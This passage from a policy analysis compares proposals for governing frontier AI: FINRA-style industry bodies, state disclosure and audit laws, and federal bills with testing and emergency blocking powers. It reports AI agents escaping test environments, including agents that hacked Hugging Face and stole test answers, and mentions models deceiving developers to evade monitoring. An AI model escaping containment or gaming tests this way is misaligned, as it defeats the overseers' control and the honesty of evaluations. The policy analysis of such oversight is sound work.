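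Without the defense, developers have a less clear reason to pay for an assessment. Hadfield and Freedman expect insurers to offer lower premiums to developers that pass, and large customers and government agencies to insist on an assessment. The September accord also commits its signatories to using an independent outside auditor, and a state list of qualified assessors would help them pick one. But if a developer commissions an audit and ignores its findings, opposing lawyers could use the audit against it in a lawsuit, so some companies may choose not to commission one.

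As proposed by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan in 2025, a separate California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enroll with the state before carrying out audits that state law requires. It would also let members of the public report auditors for misconduct. This would make it easier to exclude bad auditors, but it would not give developers any new reason to hire good ones.

### Where FINRA's power comes from

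The other design has a single overseer, so developers cannot shop around for a lenient one. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates thousands of brokerage firms. Congress made this kind of self-regulatory organization possible in 1938, when it allowed associations of brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and police their own members. FINRA was formed in 2007, when one of these associations merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

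FINRA writes rules, examines firms, tests individual brokers and punishes violations. The industry funds it, mostly through membership fees and charges on trades. The SEC must approve most of its rules, can change them, and hears appeals from members that FINRA has punished. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that public representatives must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board. Critics still accuse FINRA of going easy on large firms.

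Firms obey FINRA because federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to belong to it. Expulsion therefore puts a broker out of business. If membership were optional, a firm could respond to a large fine by resigning.

Even with this legal backing, courts limit what a private regulator can do on its own. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body cannot use that much government power without supervision. An AI body that banned a model on its own authority would invite the same challenge. It would be safer for the body to recommend a ban and for a federal agency to confirm it, though the agency would need enough expertise to disagree.

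An AI body would also need its own law. The SEC has explicit authority to delegate power to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). Kahn calls it the only federal agency with that authority, but Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission a similar role in 2005 over the organization that sets reliability standards for the power grid. Those laws cover securities and electricity, not AI. A president could encourage AI developers to join a voluntary body, but forcing them to join would almost certainly require an act of Congress.

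### Google's Frontier AI Regulatory Organization

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) applies the FINRA model to AI. It proposes an industry-funded frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, with a board of independent directors and company representatives. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it. Google argues that such a body could pay market salaries, which would help it recruit people who might otherwise work for a developer, and that its staff could hold security clearances.

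A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. It would then have to publish a safety framework, including how it protects unreleased models from theft. Before releasing a significantly new model, it would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and used appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. An independent auditor would check each year whether the company had kept to its framework. These audits would at first be procedural. Google expects audits of the models themselves to begin after the FARO has adopted technical standards for them to meet.

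The plan is weakest at release. Google says a FARO could verify developers' safety practices before a launch, but the only step it describes at that stage is the developer's own statement. The plan does not require a developer to wait for a reply. A false statement could bring penalties later, much as it can under a disclosure law, but the company would still decide whether to release.

Google's rules for auditors also favor the companies. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, and a company could respond to problems and propose fixes before the auditor finished the report. The final report would go to the FARO in confidence. Some confidentiality is justified, since a detailed account of weak defenses would help attackers. But the public would see a company's promises and not the auditor's verdict on whether it had kept them. An auditor limited to a standard set of documents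 could also miss a problem that the company had not written down.

Google supports its case by listing existing bodies that it says write and enforce binding rules, subject to a government agency's ultimate veto. FINRA and the power grid organization fit that description well. The American Medical Association, also on the list, does not, because it is a professional association that doctors may choose not to join, and state medical boards issue and revoke their licenses.

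### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, went further in an essay on July 14, proposing a US-led standards body that would test the models itself. As Kahn describes the plan, leading developers would pay for the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of the open-source community. The body would test models' abilities to decide which ones count as frontier models. It would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security dangers.

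Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release according to Nguyen and colleagues, or at least 30 days before according to Kahn. The body would use that time to test them for dangerous abilities, including skill at cyberattacks, biology and deception. Once its tests had proved effective, passing them could become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Constantin (2026) writes in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that Hassabis also wants the body to be able to slow the industry down if necessary.

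Compulsory testing would turn the body from an advisory service into something close to a licensing authority. While testing is voluntary, a developer can release a model despite a bad result, or not submit it at all. Once testing is compulsory, the developer would have to fix the problem or give up the American market. Hassabis's plan makes testing compulsory only after the tests are proven to work, but he would need to say who judges the proof and by what date. Otherwise the companies paying for the body could prolong the voluntary stage indefinitely by disputing the quality of the tests.

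A compulsory test would apply to foreign developers that wanted American customers. Kahn thinks it could become a global standard, much as other countries often rely on US drug approvals. It would not cover a model that a foreign government built for its own military, and it would be harder to enforce against open-weight models because anyone can download one from a server abroad.

### Supporters and critics

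Hassabis's plan won unusually broad support from technology executives. Kahn lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its AI head, Mustafa Suleyman, among those who endorsed it. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, said the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation. His reason suggests that the plan appealed both to supporters who wanted more oversight than the industry had and to others who wanted to avoid a public regulator. A self-regulatory body could satisfy both groups as long as its strength was left undecided.

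In July, a Bloomberg article carried by Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, reported that OpenAI had made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. This came soon after the export-control directive that interrupted access to Anthropic's models. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. Unlike these interventions, a standing body with published tests would at least tell developers in advance what they had to pass.

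Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs the safety research group LawZero, accepted the practical case for making participation voluntary at first. But he said the system also needed a precise plan for becoming mandatory and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Others rejected the idea outright, including the technology analyst Carmi Levy, who called it a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry determined to race ahead whatever the harm.

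In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026), former Treasury official Graham Steele draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The law professor Stavros Gadinis is more worried about political control. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he argues that companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits rather than a regulator under the White House. Their concerns are compatible. An industry body needs a public supervisor with real power over it, and that supervisor needs some protection from the president.

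Nguyen and colleagues accept that the FINRA model could work but point out that AI differs from stockbroking. They write that FINRA inspections have never produced a national security secret, whereas tests of frontier models quickly would. An AI oversight body would also have early access to every leading developer's models, making it a prime target for spies. They recommend deciding in advance which findings to publish, which to share only with the developer and which to classify.

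They would also split the proposed body into parts. Money from outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, while AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software. Separate institutions with a record of public service would run the tests. Companies would have to promise both funding and access to their models, including those used only internally, in a single commitment lasting several years, so that no developer could quietly withdraw either one. This is a better design than a single body that does everything, because a company unhappy with a test result would have no financial leverage over the people who wrote the standard. But it needs someone else to pay for the standards, most likely the government.

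The number of members also matters. FINRA oversees thousands of firms and can expel one with little effect on its budget or the stock market. An AI body might have six members. If they contributed equally, each would provide about 17 percent of its budget, and expelling one could remove some of the country's most widely used models from sale. The body would therefore need lesser penalties that it was willing to use, such as delaying a single model or requiring extra tests. Ball's commission has much the same problem with Regulator C.

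The two designs can also be combined. Under Google's plan, one body would eventually set the standards, and independent auditors would compete to check whether developers met them. Competition could make audits cheaper without letting developers choose an easier standard, though they could still look for a lenient auditor.

### What became of the plan

The White House was interested within days. Claims Journal reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. Trump had not yet seen it. Officials had not settled what tests the body would run or who would pay for it. The SEC's role was also unclear, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies. The SEC knows how to supervise a self-regulatory organization, but it has no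 particular expertise in biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The administration circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organization for developers of the most advanced models. The order then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The companies went ahead without it, and on September 15 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

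The White House accord followed two weeks later and relies on the companies' own promises. "They're going to be policing each other," Trump told reporters, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort, Rugaber and colleagues reported. The accord encouraged the companies to meet regularly to establish safety standards, roughly as a self-regulatory organization does, but without the power to enforce them.

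In early October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton had supervised FINRA as chairman of the SEC. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen predicted that Clayton would implicitly approve the companies forming their own organization, with voluntary guidance from the task force. Nguyen recommended adding members from outside the six companies, including public-interest groups and hospitals and banks that use AI. If the organization rejected their advice, these members could complain publicly or take the matter to a government overseer.

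In late October, the task force was still working out the government's relationship with developers, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By early December, Congress had not passed a law giving any AI organization powers like FINRA's. The developers could write standards together, but a company that disliked them could still withdraw.

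## Public laws that require disclosure and audits

Compliance with a statute is mandatory, whereas a developer can leave a voluntary standards body. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to explain how they handle severe risks and to report certain accidents. Illinois also requires an outside audit. None of the four laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

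### The case for collecting evidence first

The approach developed in California after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and the state convened a group of experts. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended "trust but verify." In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a scaled-down successor to the vetoed bill.

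*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes lawmakers as facing an evidence dilemma. They may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. A disclosure law lets companies choose their own precautions but requires them to show what they chose and why, so that lawmakers can base later rules on what happened.

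Suppose six developers each have five incidents a year in which a model escapes from a test environment. Each company can learn from its own five, but an agency that receives all 30 reports might notice that 20 involved the same flaw, and the legislature could then write a rule about it. Mistakes also do less harm under this approach, because an unnecessary report wastes some staff time, while an unnecessary ban keeps a useful product off the market.

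The idea also has support on the right. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But the argument depends on companies submitting reports with useful detail to someone who can act on them.

### What each law requires

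The state laws place most of their duties on large developers of the most powerful models. The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, with extra ones for models that pose "systemic risk." A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. The EU column covers the models with extra duties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
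|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 | Signed July 2026 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Send to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary where needed |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
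| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on severe risks | No specific protection | Similar to California | General EU whistleblower law |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year | Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher |
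| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a state office that writes rules | Attorney general | European Commission |

**Frameworks.** A developer's framework must set out danger thresholds and responses, and describe how the developer protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and how it decides on internal use. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any important change within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a report on the model's intended uses and risks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, considers the three states' transparency provisions substantially identical (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

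These provisions make a company's promises legally binding, but the company still decides what to promise. In February, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development. SB 53 allowed this because a developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

**Incident reports.** All three states define a "critical safety incident" the same way, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The definition covers four kinds of event, three of which count only if someone is harmed. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A developer can therefore lose control of a model without having to report it.

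California also requires large developers to send its emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These summaries could be more valuable than incident reports, since companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict officials from sharing such summaries, so federal agencies that need them might not get them.

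**Whistleblowers.** SB 53 forbids retaliation against covered employees who report a serious danger, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. However, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly protects reports of illegal conduct.

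**Audits.** Lawmakers in California and New York considered requiring outside audits but dropped the idea, according to CSIS. Illinois' law does require annual independent audits of developers' safety practices, according to *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). Bullock thinks the provision is well designed but doubts that Illinois can make it work. Auditors must show "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted standards, but the law doesn't explicitly empower any agency to define either. Because the developer also chooses and pays the auditor, Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing their clients as little trouble as possible.

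**Penalties.** For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. California's would be $1 million per violation, which such a company earns in under half an hour. CSIS found that the EU law also covers more models and more kinds of harm than any state law, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Developers don't need approval before releasing a model, but the Commission can test it and require them to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market.

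### What the laws have revealed so far

Critics of SB 53 predicted that it would change little, and Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough." The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

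The first large test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. At a state hearing on August 10, an official from the governor's emergency services office said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and those did not trigger SB 53 either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The public learned about the Hugging Face hack because the victim announced it on July 16 and OpenAI took responsibility five days later.

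Arnold and Llerena explain how such a serious event could fall outside the definition. The agents broke out of their test environment and stole the answers to the test, but nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had just used every available means to finish the task, and it was even harder to show that the incident had materially raised the risk of catastrophe. A regulator would want a report to answer these questions, but under the state laws, the developer must answer them before it knows whether it has to file one.

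A broader definition would still have left gaps. The deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Even if the law had applied, SB 53's 15-day deadline would have allowed OpenAI to report later than it did. The state laws also require little more than a date and a short summary, so officials could have received a report that left out how the agents escaped. Fifteen states jointly pressed OpenAI for answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

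California then used older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 and sued it on November 16. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which agents escaped its control during testing, but had made only 27 of them public.

The first page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. Xinhua reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation of the competition law. If a court counted 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, though it could count differently. The requests for court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits matter more. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the state was singling out the company over a challenge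 every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Published frameworks have been more useful than incident reports, because outsiders can compare a company's conduct with what its framework says. In February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that its framework therefore called for special safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous," Fortune (2026) reported. SB 53 lets a prosecutor take such a dispute to court, when previously only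 the company's reputation would have been at stake.

But a company that makes detailed commitments takes on more legal risk than one that makes hardly any, because vague promises are harder to break. Bullock writes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its precautions in general terms, and he sees no realistic way for California to demand more. Minimum standards for what a framework must contain would reduce the disadvantage of making detailed commitments, and an agency could update those standards more easily than a legislature could.

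The critics are therefore largely right about incident reporting as California wrote it, but their case against disclosure in general is weaker. The most important new number, the 80 incidents, reportedly came from OpenAI's own account to investigators, which suggests that compelled disclosure can reveal a lot when officials can ask follow-up questions. It is also too early to judge the confidential part of SB 53, because the emergency services office does not have to issue its first annual summary of incident reports until January 2027. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires that summary to omit trade secrets and anything that would compromise cybersecurity or national security.

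Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report unexpected behavior and security failures before anyone is harmed, including those involving unreleased models. Agencies could adjust the list of reportable events and investigate further. A developer busy containing an incident could send a short notice first and the details later. Arnold and Llerena warn that a badly designed reporting requirement could discourage companies from looking for problems. If a developer must report only what its risk assessments find, it can avoid reporting by doing fewer assessments, so they also recommend a minimum standard for assessments. Since the hack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web.

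### The White House and the states

The states acted while Congress did not. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, he said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The Trump administration has put more effort into stopping state laws than into replacing them. Its allies in Congress tried to use a budget bill to impose a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove it.

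Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws," according to CSIS. The order could not cancel those laws itself, because preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has to come from Congress or from an agency using power that Congress gave it. The funding threat could work even where a lawsuit would fail, because a state might drop a law rather than risk losing a federal grant it depends on. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws.

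State officials have resisted federal preemption of state AI laws. According to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*), Bonta joined a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general who urged Congress not to put preemption into a defense bill. They argued that states must be able to protect residents, especially children, from the risks of AI.

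### The case for one national rule

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, he warns that a patchwork of costly local policies would weaken the United States in its competition with China. He objects that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation." Most developers will not build a separate model for each state, so California's rules can affect users in Texas who cannot vote in California.

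*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) makes a constitutional version of the argument. Perault and Ramaswamy work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a financial interest in lighter rules for AI startups. Courts read the Constitution's commerce clause as a limit on state laws that excessively burden trade between states, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Perault and Ramaswamy think some state AI laws exceed that limit because the laws impose large costs elsewhere for small local benefits. They want Congress to govern the national AI market and states to police harmful uses within their borders.

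The argument that state laws create a patchwork is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. Only three states have passed frontier laws of this kind, and the laws overlap so much that a developer could satisfy all of them by reporting incidents within 72 hours and commissioning the Illinois audit. California's SB 53 also lets the state's emergency services office recognize federal incident-reporting requirements that are at least as strict as the state's, so developers wouldn't have to report twice.

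Competence is a better reason for federal action. Bullock argues that only the federal government has the staff, money and legal authority to manage serious national security risks, and that it needs to start building expertise years before an emergency. He cites the June directive against Anthropic's models as an example of what happens otherwise. Officials improvised with export-control powers that Congress did not design for AI, and the company had no formal chance to respond.

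### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft under which the federal government would adopt much of the state system and strengthen it. In return, the states would stop regulating AI development for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws in detail.

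The federal proposal would require large developers to publish frameworks, much as SB 53 does. They would report critical incidents to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The federal definition of a critical incident would not require actual harm, as SB 53's does, but it would leave out the category for models that deceive their developers. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation.

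The draft would go furthest on audits. Each large developer would have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The auditor would check whether the company had obeyed the law and whether its precautions were good enough. CAISI could order an extra audit after a serious incident. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for frameworks, which would address the problem Bullock sees at xAI. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI.

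Bullock considered this the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but he identified two gaps. CAISI could punish a developer for refusing to hire an auditor, but the draft does not clearly oblige the developer to fix the problems the auditor finds. The draft also would protect employees only when they report violations of federal law, even though a company can create serious danger without breaking the law. Trahan's office signaled that it might fix both gaps.

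He objects mainly to the preemption clause, which he thinks makes the draft harmful on balance. The clause would block any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. The draft defines development as everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. States could still regulate what happens after deployment, but the two stages are hard to separate. For example, a state might forbid chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves. A court might treat that law as regulating development if a developer could obey it only by retraining the model, even though it applies to deployed products.

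Bullock expects courts to judge a law by its effect rather than its label. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from animals that could not walk. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and the Court found that the sales ban worked as one. By the same reasoning, he thinks the AI draft would almost certainly override parts of Texas's and Colorado's AI laws and might threaten many states' protections for children who use chatbots.

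He worries even more about laws that states have not written yet. California, New York and Illinois passed modest laws as a foundation, and he expects growing risks would make stronger ones politically possible between 2027 and 2029, when the clause could be in force. Congress moves slowly, so a framework that was good enough for 2026 might then be the only one available. The three-year limit reduces this danger, but that is still a long time in this field.

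Bullock would accept a narrower deal in which federal rules on transparency, incident reports and audits replaced only state rules on the same subjects. That seems better, since it would give frontier developers a single system without giving up child-safety laws that the draft does not replace. But it might be harder to pass. Obernolte had sought broad preemption for months before Trahan agreed to work with him, and some supporters of the draft may care more about blocking state laws than about creating federal ones.

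Congress had not enacted the draft by early December, and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place. State laws therefore still apply to developers, and New York's 72-hour reporting deadline takes effect in January.

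## Government approval, public ownership and bans

State disclosure laws do not let officials keep a dangerous model off the market. Several proposals would give the federal government more control. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined groups as different as Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies in telling the Senate that "tech companies cannot be allowed to set their own rules" on safety. The groups asked for mandatory standards written by government but did not say who should make the final decision to release a model. The main proposals differ most on that question.

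### Mandatory testing without a veto

The mildest proposal is OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2 as a blueprint for federal law. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI would assess each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, even because it lacked staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

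A warning can have some force even without the power to veto a release. Suppose CAISI reports that a model's safeguards against weapons requests fail in one of every ten attempts, and the developer releases it unchanged. Customers and insurers would know about the flaw, and after an attack, victims could show a jury that the company had ignored a specific warning. OpenAI's plan leaves developers open to such lawsuits because it rejects blanket legal protection for them. It also does not give one office the power to decide which models people may use.

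Khan (2026) comments on the blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan considers public findings and liability workable for most of the plan but weakest against catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo them. In Khan's view, an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is "not really a gate" and works more like a well-funded government testing team with a disclosure rule.

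The deadline makes the problem worse, because developers would escape evaluation just when CAISI was busiest. Suppose the law allows 30 days, CAISI has two teams, and each team needs 25 days per model. If six developers submit models in the same week, CAISI finishes two on time and the other four can go on sale untested. Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to its workload or replacing automatic permission with a limited extension. In this example, a 30-day extension would still leave two models untested, so CAISI would also need more staff.

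OpenAI's plan also ties the government's test to public release. That is too late for accidents like the Hugging Face hack, which began inside a test environment, although private assessors would periodically review developers' internal use of models. OpenAI writes that no single lab should decide the pace of AI development, but each lab would still decide when to release its own models. CAISI's findings could persuade Congress to act, but probably not in time to stop a particular release.

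### Emergency orders in the July FRONTIER Act

A power to block AI models can work like an emergency brake, letting them go on sale unless an official intervenes, or like a license, keeping them off the market until an official agrees. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026, H.R. 9925, took the first approach. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, says it grew out of the nearly 300-page Great American AI Act draft.

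Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, internal use or deployment after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk." The bill defined a catastrophe as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get advance notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip that step in an emergency. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days after the request to decide. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. If the developer requested a hearing on day 5 and the Secretary ruled on day 35, the order would lapse on day 42 unless a final order replaced it.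 A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on the facts at that time.

These rules would be a large improvement on the June directive against Anthropic's models, which gave the company no formal chance to respond. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. However, the Secretary could choose the hearing officer, and courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one followed. A model that earned $20 billion a year would lose about $2.5 billion in sales over 45 days, possibly without a judge examining the evidence. That may be justified to stop a real emergency, but the power to issue such orders also gives the Secretary considerable leverage over a company that has done nothing wrong.

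According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), these orders would be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could therefore no longer use export controls for that purpose. A violation would cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful one would be a crime.

Between emergencies, the largest developers would have to hire licensed private verifiers, which would refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. The verifiers would check whether, with the developer's precautions in place, a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That standard could permit a lot of danger. A model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $10 billion. Yet many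 people who would suffer in the disaster might gain little from the model. The result also depends on the probability of disaster, which nobody knows how to estimate well.

Trahan has since revised the bill without Rep. Jay Obernolte, who co-led the July version. She says they are still talking, but he has not formally joined the revision. The July version would have stopped states from adding certain obligations for frontier developers, while the revision leaves stronger state laws in place.

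### The three bills in December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI that Congress had by early December. Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have circulated a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. The third proposal is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

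| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside AI companies |
| Role of government before release | Can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | Must approve an advanced model | Sets safety standards and can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
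| Republican sponsor | None | None | Maloy |

The idea of blocking models predates these bills. An earlier Senate bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain chips and cloud computing. After the Hugging Face hack, House members introduced a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block models and impose a duty of care on AI companies, but would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

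MONITOR goes furthest in changing what happens when officials do nothing. The developer has to wait, whereas under FRONTIER a model can go on sale if the regulator is too busy to look at it. This protects the public when the regulator is overloaded, but a staff shortage could also delay safe and useful products. Schiff (2026) argued for closer oversight in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, saying that Congress had left social media companies to regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. He wanted the law to require independent monitors inside every AI company.

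Under the SAFE AI Act draft, public employees would test models before internal use as well as before public release, so they could catch dangers that a test just before release would miss. In the commentary on OpenAI's plan, Khan argues that private assessors are useful when a government has too many products to inspect, but that with roughly five frontier developers, public testers could be quicker to set up and more independent. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Maloy saying that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models took against outsiders.

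The draft's most unusual provision would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improved, or how much computing power and other resources the developer put into them, and require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research.

Limits on resources would slow progress without stopping it. In the earlier example, computing power and efficiency each triple every year, for a combined ninefold gain. If CAISI let developers only double their computing power each year, the annual gain would still be sixfold (2 × 3). After two years, the total gain would be 36-fold instead of 81-fold. To control progress more tightly, CAISI would have to limit the models' abilities directly, which requires a measure of ability that companies cannot easily game.

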